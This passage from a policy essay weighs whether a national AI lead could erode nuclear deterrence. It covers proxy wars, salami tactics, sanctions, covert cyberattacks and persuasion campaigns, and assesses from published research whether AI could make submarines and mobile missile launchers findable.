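Goldstein and Salib (2025) apply this reasoning to the AI race in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. They point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans did not care enough about Ukraine to risk a Russian nuclear strike. They also describe an informal convention that nuclear powers do not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons in proxy wars, in which a great power fights its rival through someone else's army. Such wars stay conventional, and the side with the better conventional forces can usually expect to win.

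An AI leader could therefore start proxy wars with impunity. Goldstein and Salib think this might lead to much more war without much increasing the risk of all-out nuclear war, as long as the leader did not invade nuclear-armed states. If the United States lost the AI race, its arsenal would probably still protect American territory. But Washington could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, so it would lose its ability to police distant regions.

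They are probably right about the general pattern, but the convention is weaker than they suggest. Russian officials have repeatedly made nuclear threats over Ukraine, which seem to have made Western governments more cautious about what aid they sent and when. The better-armed side also loses many wars of this kind. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States lost to its enemies in Vietnam and to the Taliban despite unquestionable technological dominance and many years of trying to impose its preferences.

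### Snyder's paradox

The stability-instability paradox, the idea that safety from nuclear war encourages smaller conflicts, long predates the debate about AI. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) quotes the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who wrote in the 1960s that "stability in the strategic nuclear balance tends to destabilize the conventional balance". During the Cold War, American strategists therefore worried that Soviet leaders would feel free to invade Western Europe once each side's nuclear arsenal deterred the other from using its own.

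*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager 2015, unpublished draft) uses a simple game to explain how conventional war could become more likely when neither side gains from a nuclear first strike. Either of two nuclear states can start a conventional war. If one does, both decide simultaneously whether to launch a nuclear first strike. Suppose American forces could destroy most of China's arsenal by going first. In any war, Chinese leaders would expect that strike and would rather launch first. American leaders would know this and have even more reason to hurry. Both governments can see that a conventional war would turn nuclear, so neither starts one. If neither side could gain by striking first, a conventional war might stay conventional, and a government that dislikes the status quo may decide to fight.

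On this account, smaller wars could still happen if AI left both nuclear arsenals secure. They would be rarer but far more dangerous if AI made one arsenal vulnerable.

Jervis objected that a challenger could never be sure of keeping a small war under control. Powell built this risk into a later model, which Bailo and Goldsmith use to work out when the paradox should apply. In the model, the more conventional force a challenger uses, the better its chance of winning and the greater the risk of nuclear war. A strong challenger that cares less about the outcome than the defender does may therefore hold back much of its strength.

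For example, suppose a state that leads in AI wants an island worth 20 to it and counts nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. An all-out attack with a 90 percent chance of success and a 3 percent risk of nuclear war is worth 18 minus 30, or −12. A small operation with a 60 percent chance of success and a 0.5 percent risk is worth 12 minus 5, or 7, so the state should use the smaller force. If better drones raised that force's chance of success to 80 percent without adding to the risk, the operation would be worth 11. AI might therefore help most by letting the state do more with forces too small to cause panic.

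The weaker state can respond by making even small attacks more dangerous, for instance by keeping nuclear forces close to the disputed area. In Powell's account of South Asia, fear of nuclear war helps the weaker side. It keeps India from using its full strength, so Pakistan can start small conflicts that India would otherwise punish with a conventional attack. A state that has fallen behind in AI might exploit a stronger rival's caution in the same way.

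### Statistical tests

Researchers have tested the paradox in several ways, with conflicting results. Rauchhaus (2009) compared pairs of states across the whole international system. When both had nuclear weapons, war was much less likely, but they took more risks in smaller disputes, as Snyder would have expected.

Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, studied pairs of states from 1945 to 2000 and controlled for earlier conflict between them. Without that control, a study could attribute conflict to nuclear weapons when it came from an older rivalry. India and Pakistan, for example, fought several wars before either had a usable bomb. Bell and Miller found that when both states in a pair had nuclear weapons, wars between them were not significantly rarer, and smaller clashes were neither significantly rarer nor significantly more common. They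 contrast this with earlier work suggesting that such pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war.

Bailo and Goldsmith object that both studies rely on comparisons with irrelevant countries. Their own data include more than 13,000 pairs in which neither state has nuclear weapons, and only 44 in which both do. Botswana and Costa Rica, for example, have no reason to fight, yet they count as much as India and Pakistan. Even among the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no recorded military conflict while both states had nuclear weapons, and some of those are allies, such as Britain and France.

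They instead used a method called synthetic control to study three rivalries. For India and Pakistan, they combined data from other pairs of states to closely match the two countries' record of conflict before 1990, when they consider Pakistan to have acquired the bomb. They used this combination to estimate how much the two would have fought after 1990 if they had not both had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan fought more than this estimate, as the paradox predicts. China and India did not fight more than estimated, and neither did North Korea and the United States, though there were only a few years of data after North Korea's first test.

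Kroenig and Trager looked only at pairs of nuclear states from 1950 to 1992. They counted a pair as stable if each state could deliver a nuclear weapon to the other's homeland. Moving from unstable to stable was associated with a 950 percent increase in the probability of a military dispute. Their evidence suggests that this association didn't arise because states expecting conflict had built the missiles. But the sample contains only 46 disputes, and having a missile that can reach an enemy is a very crude measure of a secure second strike.

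Atwell and Logan's *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026), probably the most relevant recent study, argues that earlier research got mixed results because it overlooked indirect conflict. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's podcast episode about the article, *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, lists proxy wars, military aid, covert action and cyber operations as examples. Atwell and Logan find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in such conflict. This fits Goldstein and Salib's prediction well, though great powers with global interests would probably support opposing sides in many wars even without nuclear weapons.

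Two other results suggest that a nuclear arsenal does restrain a state's opponents. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) found that in international crises from 1945 to 2000, opponents of nuclear states were more reluctant to use violence, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (Suh, 2023) reanalysed Bell and Miller's data and found that nuclear-armed states were less likely to be targeted in military disputes.

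The evidence that secure arsenals cause small direct wars is weak. There is better, though newer, evidence that they cause indirect conflict. None of these studies tests what happens when one nuclear state gains a large technological lead over another.

### Fighting at the edges

AI could make conventional forces better at finding targets, coordinating drones and replacing losses. Azerbaijan's use of drones in Nagorno-Karabakh suggests how this could help an AI leader seize marginal territory. But drones helped Ukraine hold back the Russian advance, as Fearon notes in Kreps and colleagues, so better technology can also help defend such territory.

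A quick victory may also be less likely to turn nuclear by accident. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* models wars in which a state's conventional forces affect both who wins and how long the fighting lasts, and therefore the chance of an accidental nuclear exchange. The model predicts a more peaceful nuclear era, in which the wars that do occur may be more aggressive and decisive. A state with an AI lead that could seize an island in two days would leave less time for such an accident than one that needed two months. But a rapid defeat might also make the loser's government fear for its survival, and it could then use nuclear weapons deliberately.

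South Asia shows how hard it is to tell what nuclear weapons contribute to such conflicts. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani forces crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied heights near Kargil. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people. India drove the Pakistanis back but never crossed the line. Bailo and Goldsmith describe how scholars disagree about why. India's army chief at the time said the government wanted international support, while political scientist Sumit Ganguly inferred that Indian leaders mainly feared Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

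India has since become bolder. It sent soldiers across the Line of Control in Kashmir in 2016 and bombed a target inside Pakistan in 2019. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, it fired missiles at what it called terrorist camps and then attacked Pakistani air bases, some of which probably had nuclear roles. Pakistan shot down some Indian aircraft and fired missiles and drones of its own. The fighting ended after four days.

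Each Indian attack on Pakistan went further than the last without leading to nuclear use, which is good evidence that a stronger state can gradually escalate its attacks on a nuclear-armed neighbour. The attacks are much weaker evidence of successful coercion, because India took no territory and Pakistan kept its claim to Kashmir. Chinese-made fighters and missiles also helped Pakistan fight back, so a state without the best technology may be able to get it from a partner.

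Experiencing a crisis may also make leaders more careful. The political scientist Michael Cohen argues that the paradox explains conflict in South Asia, but that the resulting challenges don't continue in the long run. He suggests that Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, may have moderated his foreign policy after a ten-month military standoff with India that ended in 2002.

### Technology, trade and sanctions

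An AI leader could also pressure a rival by controlling things the rival needs. These might include the best AI models and the chips that run them, and later the medicines, machines and industrial processes that AI helps to invent. If most other countries relied on the leader for these, it could make them choose between its technology and trade with the rival. The rival could not credibly threaten nuclear war over an export ban.

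The United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. The restrictions have made computing more expensive for Chinese companies, but they haven't changed Beijing's position on Taiwan, and they have given China a strong reason to make its own chips. A country that leads in AI can also depend on its rival. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and weapons. After China announced stricter rules that October, Washington agreed to suspend some of its own export restrictions in return for a pause in those rules. Both countries had secure nuclear arsenals, and each still won concessions from the other through economic pressure.

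The Suez crisis of 1956 may be the clearest case of economic coercion succeeding against a nuclear-armed state. Britain, which had tested its first atomic bomb four years earlier, invaded Egypt with France and Israel. The United States refused to support the falling pound, and the British government soon agreed to withdraw. But Britain was an American ally that depended on American financial help, and leaving Egypt did not threaten its survival.

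Sanctions have a poorer record when the target cares more about the issue. The United States imposed them on India and Pakistan after their 1998 nuclear tests, and neither gave up its weapons. Western governments froze about half of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022 and cut off much of its trade, but Russia kept fighting. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the record of using sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns to coerce nuclear-armed states is "extremely mixed, to put it very generously". His main example was North Korea, which has resisted the United States and South Korea even though their combined economy is roughly 1,000 times the size of its own.

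These failures may have little to do with nuclear weapons, since Cuba and Iran have also resisted decades of sanctions without them. Governments often prefer hardship to giving up something they consider essential. AI could make the hardship worse if the leading country controlled something no other country could supply. But the rival would probably foresee that dependence and spend heavily to avoid it, as China has done with chips.

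Economic pressure can weaken a state even if it never gives in. In the earlier example of compounding growth, the AI leader was about 2.3 times as capable as its rival after ten years. If sanctions cut the rival's growth from 30 to 25 percent a year, the leader would be about 3.4 times as capable over the same period (1.1 × (1.4/1.25)¹⁰).

### Attacks that nobody admits to

Cyberattacks and sabotage could have a similar effect on growth. AI can search software for weaknesses and try thousands of ways to break in at once, so an AI leader could attack far more factories, banks and laboratories than human hackers could. If it kept each attack small and hid its role, the victim might not know it had an enemy to retaliate against. Mueller, also in Kreps and colleagues, points out that sabotage, assassination and cyberattacks may stay covert, which makes threats of punishment less effective.

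An attacker that stays hidden will find it hard to coerce a rival, though, because the rival has to know who is causing the damage and what policy change would end it. Secret attacks are therefore better for slowing a rival down than for making it obey. Even then, a long series of unexplained failures in one country would eventually look suspicious.

Past cyber operations give little reason to expect that they can coerce a rival. Most experts attribute Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, to the United States and Israel. Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, replaced the machines and continued to enrich uranium. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese government hackers had broken into the networks of American energy, water and transport companies, apparently so they could disrupt them in a future conflict. The United States has made no known concession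 because of this access, but the hackers may have been saving it for a war over Taiwan.

Fearon expects cyberattacks to make all complicated military operations less predictable. Commanders would not know whether the enemy had penetrated their systems, or whether a failure was sabotage or their own mistake. If both sides had this problem, he thinks they might be slightly less willing to start wars. The danger would be greater if one side could find every weakness in its own systems while shutting down the other's communications. Fearon thinks this could greatly strengthen that side's conventional forces, at least briefly, though he doesn't know whether it is realistic.

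Some targets would be much more dangerous to attack than others. A rival might tolerate attacks on its shipyards but treat an intrusion into nuclear command and control as preparation for a first strike, even if the hackers only wanted information.

### Changing minds

A state with an AI lead might use persuasion to get its way without making any demand. AI can write different messages for millions of people, hold long conversations with them and learn which arguments work. The leading state might use it to convince an opponent's officials that a war over some territory would be hopeless, or a third country's voters that they should change sides. The target might not notice any pressure and so would have no obvious reason to issue a nuclear threat.

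Fearon doubts that AI could quickly persuade large majorities of whatever its owner wanted. He thinks propaganda is more likely to add to distrust and division, as he believes social media has already done in democracies. Division would still harm a rival by making it harder to raise taxes, keep allies or agree on a response. But the country leading in AI wouldn't have much control over the result. Angry, distrustful citizens might elect a government more hostile to that country than the previous one.

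Russia's campaign to influence the 2016 American presidential election shows that a state can interfere in a nuclear rival's politics while staying far below the nuclear threshold, but may struggle to gain from it. The United States responded by imposing sanctions and expelling diplomats. Researchers still can't say with confidence how many votes the campaign changed. It also didn't bring Moscow a lasting improvement in American policy, since Congress tightened sanctions the following year.

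Better AI might be much more persuasive than the Russian campaign was, but the people it targeted could use their own AI systems to check its claims. Officials making decisions about war would have especially good reason to do so. A state that relied on its rival's AI for advice would be in a much worse position, which is one way technological dependence could turn into political influence.

### Ten small demands

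An AI leader could combine these kinds of pressure. Suppose it makes ten demands over several years, and its rival loses 5 by conceding each one. The demands cover matters such as patrols near a disputed reef, who builds a neighbour's data centres, and weapons sales to an ally. The rival would escalate over any single loss of 10, but it considers each demand separately and decides that 5 isn't worth a nuclear crisis. By the end it has lost 50, everything the weaker state held in the earlier war example. Strategists call this salami tactics, because the attacker takes one thin slice at a time.

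AI might help the leading state choose a series of small demands to make of its rival. It could analyze how the rival's officials had reacted to earlier demands and estimate what they would accept next. It could also help the leading state act in many places at once, so that the rival had no time to concentrate on any one of them.

The example depends on the rival's leaders never adding up their losses. If they escalate when the total reaches 10, the second demand will make them do so, and the AI leader will gain only 5. They may escalate even sooner. If they expect nine more demands to follow the first, giving in costs them 50 rather than 5, so they should be willing to run a risk of up to 5 percent over the first demand, ten times as much as if it were the only one. The AI leader could promise to stop after one or two demands, but its growing strength would make that promise hard to believe.

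The rival can also respond without nuclear weapons, by cutting off exports, arming the leader's enemies or moving troops. If it does so every time, the leader may no longer be able to make small demands at little loss to itself.

Uncertainty about the threshold is a bigger problem for the leader. The rival's government may not know in advance what would make it escalate, since that could depend on who is in office, what happened the week before, or whether a collision at sea kills 200 sailors. Suppose each demand carries a small, independent chance of starting a nuclear war, which would be a loss of 1,000 for the leader.

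| Risk from each demand | Chance of nuclear war over ten demands | Leader's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 49 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 96 |
| 2% | 18.3% | 183 |

The leader gains at most 50 from all ten demands, so the policy is worthwhile only if the risk from each stays below about half a percent. Nobody knows how to measure nuclear risks that small. According to Fearon, even AGI couldn't predict whether a war would escalate to nuclear use, because that depends on too many hidden facts and interactions. A leader might trust its AI's estimate anyway, and a run of successful demands would make the estimate look more accurate than it was.

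Splitting a large demand into smaller ones must also reduce the risk of retaliation by a larger proportion than it reduces the gain. If a demand for a tenth as much carries a tenth of the risk, making ten of them is about as dangerous as demanding everything at once. Piecemeal coercion therefore works best when each demand is small enough for the rival to ignore almost completely, which also limits how much the leader can gain in a reasonable time.

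### What Russia has tolerated

The war in Ukraine is the most thorough recent test of how much a nuclear state will tolerate. Western governments at first sent Ukraine mainly light weapons, such as shoulder-fired missiles. They later added rocket artillery, tanks and fighter aircraft, and in late 2024 several allowed Ukraine to fire their longer-range missiles into Russia. Russia warned against many of these steps but did not respond to any of them with nuclear weapons.

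The steps carried risk. In the autumn of 2022, when Russian forces were retreating, American officials took the possibility of Russian nuclear use seriously enough to warn Moscow privately. In November 2024 Russia changed its nuclear doctrine to treat an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both. The change was an attempt to make further steps look more dangerous, but the missile strikes continued.

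Scholars disagree about whether the stability-instability paradox explains the war in Ukraine. Andrew Kydd argued that it freed Russia to invade and also freed the West to send weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith (2022), in *Ignore the Paradox*, reply that there is no systematic evidence that nuclear deterrence emboldened Russia. They add that the theory doesn't define where a small conflict ends and a large one begins. For example, Kydd thought direct fighting between nuclear powers would cross an important line, but India and Pakistan fought each other directly at Kargil. This is a fair criticism of the paradox as a guide to policy. Russia might well have invaded a weaker neighbour that had no allies even if nobody had nuclear weapons.

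Russia has put up with much more Western pressure than many people expected in 2022, which is encouraging for an AI leader. But it is discouraging that years of sanctions, military aid to Ukraine and battlefield losses hurt Russia without making it give up the territory it had taken.

Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers on June 1, 2025 came closest to the nuclear deterrent itself. Ukrainian agents smuggled small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at several air bases where Russia keeps nuclear-capable aircraft. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Russia's published doctrine lists attacks that would undermine its nuclear response among the possible reasons for nuclear use, but Russia answered with large conventional missile and drone attacks.

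Ukraine's attack on Russia's bombers is evidence that a state can suffer a serious non-nuclear attack on part of its nuclear force without using nuclear weapons in response. But the attack left Russia's submarines and land-based missiles untouched, so Russia could clearly still retaliate. Russia was also using the same bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, which made them ordinary military targets. And Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, so it could not have followed up with a nuclear first strike. If American drones destroyed Chinese missile trucks during a crisis, Chinese leaders would have much more reason to expect a nuclear attack.

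The operation was cheap, and an AI leader could presumably do something similar on a far larger scale. The operation also supports Fearon's point that a weaker state could smuggle nuclear bombs past a missile defence.

### From lost influence to lost security

An AI lead most clearly threatens a rival's influence beyond its borders, which a nuclear arsenal does almost nothing to protect. So Goldstein and Salib are probably right that the loser of an AI race would keep its territory but lose much of its power abroad.

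An AI lead leaves a nuclear rival's vital interests partly exposed, though it hardly weakens the rival's protection from conquest. China would run large risks over Taiwan, so an AI leader could not treat the island as a minor concession, but it might build up Taiwan's defences and foreign ties so gradually that no single step justified a war. The conflicts in Ukraine and South Asia suggest that nuclear states tolerate a good deal of this kind of pressure, but give much less reason to think that it makes them surrender what they care about most.

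*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that losing the AI race would be much less frightening if the winner couldn't dominate everyone else, partly because the losers might catch up in time. But they may never catch up if the winner's lead keeps growing and it uses sanctions and sabotage to slow them down.

Even so, a great power would probably not lose its deterrent through lost wealth alone. China's reported spending on nuclear weapons in 2025 was less than 0.1% of its GDP, so keeping the arsenal secure would have to become many times more expensive before China couldn't afford it. A shortage of parts and skills that money alone can't buy might be a more serious problem.

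The political danger is greater. A government whose country falls steadily behind may lose the support of its citizens and officials, as the Soviet leadership did. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons while its white minority government was under international sanctions. The weapons did not help it overcome isolation, a weak economy and resistance at home, and the government dismantled them before giving up power in 1994. Sanctions were only one cause, and South Africa never had an arsenal comparable to China's, but its government lost power without a foreign invasion.

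A ruling party that expected the same fate might start to treat fairly small losses of influence as threats to its survival. It would then take larger nuclear risks to prevent them, so a demand it had accepted five years earlier might now start a war.

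## Whether AI can find submarines and mobile missiles

A state that could find all of its rival's hidden missiles would have little need for small demands or secret sabotage. It could threaten to destroy the missiles, and the rival could no longer resist by raising the risk of nuclear war. Fearon's auction works only while some submarines or missile trucks stay hidden, so the decoupling claim depends more on whether AI can find them all than on any other technical question.

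An attacker has to detect an object, decide whether it is a nuclear submarine or launcher, and track it until a weapon arrives. In a disarming first strike, the attacker must do this for nearly all of the enemy's submarines and launchers at about the same time. AI could help with each step, but only by using information that sensors collect, and physics limits how much they can collect.

### Listening for submarines

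Submarine hunters rely mainly on sound, because light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater. Passive sonar picks up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller. It doesn't reveal the hunter, but it gives only the direction of a sound and, at best, a rough distance. Active sonar sends out pulses of sound and detects their echoes, so it can find even a silent submarine. But the submarine can usually detect the pulses from much farther away than the hunter can detect the echoes, which gives its crew time to leave.

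*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) is the most detailed recent public assessment of these methods. It cites Chinese researchers' estimates of how far away American sonar could hear a submarine in the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 kilometres wide and a main route from China's coastal seas into the Pacific. A long array of microphones on the seabed might hear a slow submarine from 5 to 63 kilometres away, and an array towed behind a ship might hear one from 1 to 6 kilometres away. A fast submarine makes far more noise, so the seabed array might hear it from up to 90 kilometres away.

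These ranges vary so much because conditions in the water vary. In the deep central part of the South China Sea, background noise can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Near Hainan, where China bases submarines, a small change in direction can make the arriving sound 100 to 1,000 times weaker. *Climate change and military power* (2024) finds that warming is also shortening acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas studied.

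Submarines have also become much quieter. In 2009 a British and a French nuclear submarine collided in the Atlantic, which Stefanick cites as evidence that such submarines can be nearly impossible to hear even from close by. Chinese submarines used to be fairly noisy. In 2009 American naval intelligence judged China's main ballistic missile submarine easier to detect than Russian attack submarines from the Cold War. According to *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, Chinese engineers have since worked on quieter mountings for machinery, apparently after studying submarines bought from Russia.

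### Magnets, lasers, wakes and drones

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the earth's magnetic field. Aircraft can detect this distortion from about a kilometre away, which is close enough to help confirm a submarine's position but too close to search an ocean. Some people claim that new quantum sensors could reach 6 kilometres. Since the distortion weakens with the cube of distance, a sensor would have to be about 216 times as sensitive to work at six times the range. Stefanick notes that decoys would also easily fool such a sensitive instrument.

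Lasers can detect objects some way down in clear water by their reflected light. But clouds block the beam, and they cover on average between half and four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. A laser on a satellite would also register any object about 10 metres across, producing many false contacts.

Radar can't penetrate far into seawater, but a moving submarine leaves turbulence and underwater waves that sometimes disturb the surface enough for radar to detect. American and Soviet scientists have studied this effect since the 1970s. The effect is strongest when a submarine moves fast near the surface and very faint when it moves slowly at depth, as ballistic missile submarines usually do.

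Underwater drones could take sensors closer to submarines, but they run short of energy. A Chinese study calculated that an American drone with an improved power source could cover 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres per hour, or about 12 days of travel, while a submarine can stay submerged for months. A group of drones could follow a submarine in relays, but each would have to call the next without being heard. If they could signal over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 drones, not counting the many more in repair or travelling to and from port.

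### Adding up weak signals

Sonar software repeatedly checks whether the latest sounds include a submarine. Making it more sensitive means it misses fewer submarines but mistakes more whales and fishing boats for them. A network that made a million checks an hour and gave a false alarm once in every 10,000 checks would produce 100 false alarms an hour, in a search for perhaps five submarines.

AI can reduce this problem by combining evidence. For example, three kinds of sensor might each report a submarine 50 percent of the time when one is there and 1 percent of the time when none is. If the odds that a given patch of water contains a submarine start at 1 to 10,000, a report from one sensor multiplies them by 50, which raises the chance to only about half a percent. If all three sensors report a submarine and their errors are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 125,000, and the chance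 becomes about 93 percent.

The three sensors would all report a real submarine only one time in eight, though, so the network would have to search often. They would also have to observe the same water at nearly the same time and transmit their data, which is difficult under water. A storm or a good decoy might fool all three at once, and then the third report would add little evidence.

In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) concludes that a threat to ballistic missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades, although many people expect AI to make the oceans transparent. Sanchez examines quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and finds that only AI processing of passive sonar offers a real improvement in detection, and that this improvement is incremental.

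Stefanick also expects modest gains. Neural networks have done best when combined with knowledge of how sound travels in the ocean, and published systems still get worse as the signal gets weaker. If sound spread evenly in all directions, software that could recognise a signal a quarter as strong would double the detection range. That would be a large achievement for AI, but shipping noise in the Barents Sea, where many Russian submarines patrol, has recently grown about tenfold per decade. Six more years of growth at that rate would cancel the gain.

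### Searching three million square kilometres

China and Russia keep most of their ballistic missile submarines in protected patrol areas near home, often called bastions. Stefanick puts the total area at about 3 million square kilometres for each country and estimates how long an American search of one country's waters might take. The scenario assumes conditions that favour the Americans. Five missile submarines each patrol a separate area whose boundaries the United States already knows. Two American attack submarines search each area, hear everything within 10 kilometres, have no false alarms and face no opposition.

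Two attack submarines moving at 10 kilometres per hour need about 63 days to sweep an area once. They would certainly find a stationary ballistic missile submarine in that time, but a moving one may enter water they have already searched. The chance of finding a moving submarine within *t* days is therefore roughly 1 − e^(−*t*/63), which is 63 percent after one sweep and reaches 95 percent only after about 180 days. The chance of finding all five submarines is about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after about 180 days.

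On the same assumptions, a longer detection range changes the result a great deal.

| Detection range | Days to sweep each area once | Chance of finding all five in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 63 | about 10% |
| 20 km | 31 | 45% |
| 50 km | 12.5 | 96% |

So AI could matter without making the ocean transparent. A fivefold increase in detection range would let hunters find all five submarines within two months, if they could then follow each one without losing it. In the simple model of sound, that increase would require detecting signals 25 times weaker. Nothing in the published work on sonar suggests that software alone can do this in shallow, noisy water.

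China and Russia would also be searching for the attack submarines. They can fill their bastions with seabed microphones, mines, drones and active sonar, and patrol above them with aircraft. The longer an attack submarine searches, the more likely it is to come within range of these defenses. If the defenders would need 20 days on average to find the attack submarine, and it would need 63 days to find its target, it has about a 76 percent chance of being found first. If the target's crew suspects it is being followed, it can also lead the follower past friendly sensors.

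But defending a bastion uses ships, aircraft and attack submarines that the navy may want elsewhere, and it shows the enemy roughly where to look. The United States avoids both problems because its very quiet submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Stefanick considers them essentially invulnerable at sea for at least the next 20 years. The safety of Chinese submarines depends more on how many attack submarines the United States assigns to hunting them. Sending ten against each country would use 20 of the roughly 50 attack submarines that the US Navy had in 2022, and it would badly need them for other work in a war over Taiwan.

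Stefanick gives two reasons for thinking that ballistic missile submarines will remain able to retaliate. First, searching for them is inherently uncertain and easy to disrupt. Second, both sides will improve their sensors at about the same pace, and sensors are easier to use close to home. If one side led in AI, its sensors would improve much faster, so part of the second reason would no longer hold. China would still have shorter supply lines and better knowledge of its own waters, but the safety of its submarines would depend more on searches being uncertain and easy to disrupt.

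### Forecasts of transparent oceans

Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues make the best-known case against relying on submarines in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), written for the Australian National University. They judge that the oceans are likely to become broadly transparent by the 2050s, and that the task of countering new detection methods "may be insuperable". They ask whether progress across many fields of science will eventually expose submarines, even if no sensor available today can do so alone.

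This forecast partly agrees with Stefanick's, which covers about 20 years. A submarine can serve for 30 or 40 years, so one launched in the 2030s might start out safe but become vulnerable before it retires. A writer at the Hoover Institution similarly suggests that drones, quantum sensors and seabed sensors might revolutionise undersea warfare in the late 2030s and 2040s, but expects the contest between hiding and finding submarines to continue for decades. If AI sped up the research, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, the change could come sooner. Neither Stefanick nor Sanchez can rule out a physical effect that nobody has thought of using.

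Some forecasts put the change much sooner. In an article for City St George's, a London university, David Stupples argues that AI could combine data from many sensors, predict where submarines will go and make the oceans far more transparent by the 2030s. Asia Times describes Chinese articles, possibly approved by the state, which claim that such a network could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. It also cites two RUSI analysts, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, who caution that the system would need several layers of connected active and passive sensors, and presumably a lot of data on what the target submarines sound like.

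Even if the 5 percent figure is right, we can infer little from it about American retaliation. China could most easily build such a network in its own coastal seas. American attack submarines might operate there in a war, but American ballistic missile submarines have no reason to. To threaten them, China would need sensors across much of the Atlantic and Pacific, and the United States would have years to notice these sensors and jam, deceive or destroy them.

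### How American submarines followed Soviet ones

Soviet submarines were vulnerable for part of the Cold War, and Moscow apparently did not know how vulnerable they were. American attack submarines, which were much quieter, waited for them near Soviet ports or found them with the help of seabed microphones. In 1978 the USS *Batfish* followed a Soviet ballistic missile submarine in the Atlantic for about six weeks.

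Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later said that US attack submarines tracked Soviet ballistic missile submarines at sea. Stefanick quotes him telling interviewers, "We could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

The CIA judged in the 1970s that Soviet officers knew of American proposals to follow their submarines and expected to meet Western submarines on the routes out to sea. But the officers don't seem to have known how often the Americans succeeded in following them. John Walker, an American navy communications specialist, sold secrets to Moscow from the late 1960s until 1985, and historians often credit him with helping to reveal the problem. The Soviet Union built quieter submarines and longer-range missiles, and kept more of its submarines in protected waters.

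This history is a good reason to doubt any government that says its submarines are safe because nobody has found one, since a country that could find them would have strong reason to keep that secret. If an AI lead gave the United States software that could recognise Chinese submarines in recordings its microphones already collect, Beijing might see no new ships or satellites and have no sign that anything had changed.

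The Cold War success is a weaker reason to expect success again. In 1985 the United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific, nearly twice the later number, and it was listening for much noisier submarines. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an acoustic advantage over China or Russia. Even the Cold War success covered only part of the Soviet arsenal, which also included well over a thousand land-based missiles.

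### Hunting missile trucks

An attacker searches for mobile launchers using satellite cameras and radar, drones, intercepted radio signals and spies. Cameras can't see through clouds and usually can't see in the dark. Radar can do both, but it has trouble with tunnels, steep valleys and traffic. Drones can watch one area for hours if they survive the enemy's air defences.

Satellites have improved much in recent decades without much help from AI. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares two generations of commercial imaging satellites. The French SPOT satellites of the 1980s and 1990s cost about $200 million each and showed details as small as 10 metres. A SkySat costs less than $5 million and shows details as small as half a metre. Two SPOT satellites could photograph a place once a day, while 21 SkySats average six times a day, and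 their owner plans to reach 30.

With six visits a day, a launcher goes about four hours between photographs, long enough to drive 160 kilometres at 40 kilometres per hour. With 30 visits, the gap is 48 minutes and the distance 32 kilometres. A launcher seen at the moment an attacker fires could still move during the missile's flight. In a 30-minute flight, it could drive up to 20 kilometres in any direction. If one warhead could wreck a launcher within 3 kilometres, the attacker would need at least 44 warheads to cover the circle it could be in. The attacker would need fewer if the launcher had to stay on a few strong roads, and perhaps only one if drones or satellites tracked it throughout the flight and could send the warhead its new position.

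AI would help most with the gaps and the volume of images. No human staff could examine every image of every road in China several times a day, but software could. It could also learn which bases launchers leave from, how long they stay in one place, and which fuel trucks and radio signals accompany them. Fetter and Sankaran point out that small satellites, drones and machine learning together could in principle identify, track and target mobile launchers. The same technologies could also improve a state's deception, communications and warning of attack.

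Lieber and Press argued in an influential 2017 article that technology is favoring those who try to find nuclear forces over those who try to hide them. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, a talk about the article, Lieber said that more accurate weapons had undercut the protection of hardened silos, while a revolution in remote sensing had undercut concealment. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a policy brief based on the article, calls the result an erosion of stalemate. Critics replied in a letter published by the American Physical Society that Lieber and Press had not compared the finders' progress with the hiders' progress. For instance, launchers may become more varied, and the finders' networks may be open to jamming. This is a strong objection to the claim that finders will win, but it leaves open the more modest claim that hiding now takes more effort.

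Thomas MacDonald of the Carnegie Endowment makes the comparison the critics asked for. His MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, examines remote sensing and the contest between hidden arsenals and the weapons that threaten them. A later paper, which he summarises in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, models how an attacker might use radar satellites and other remote sensors together. It finds that simple changes in how crews operate can easily make launchers survivable today, and that technical countermeasures, some already in use, could keep them survivable into the near future as sensors improve.

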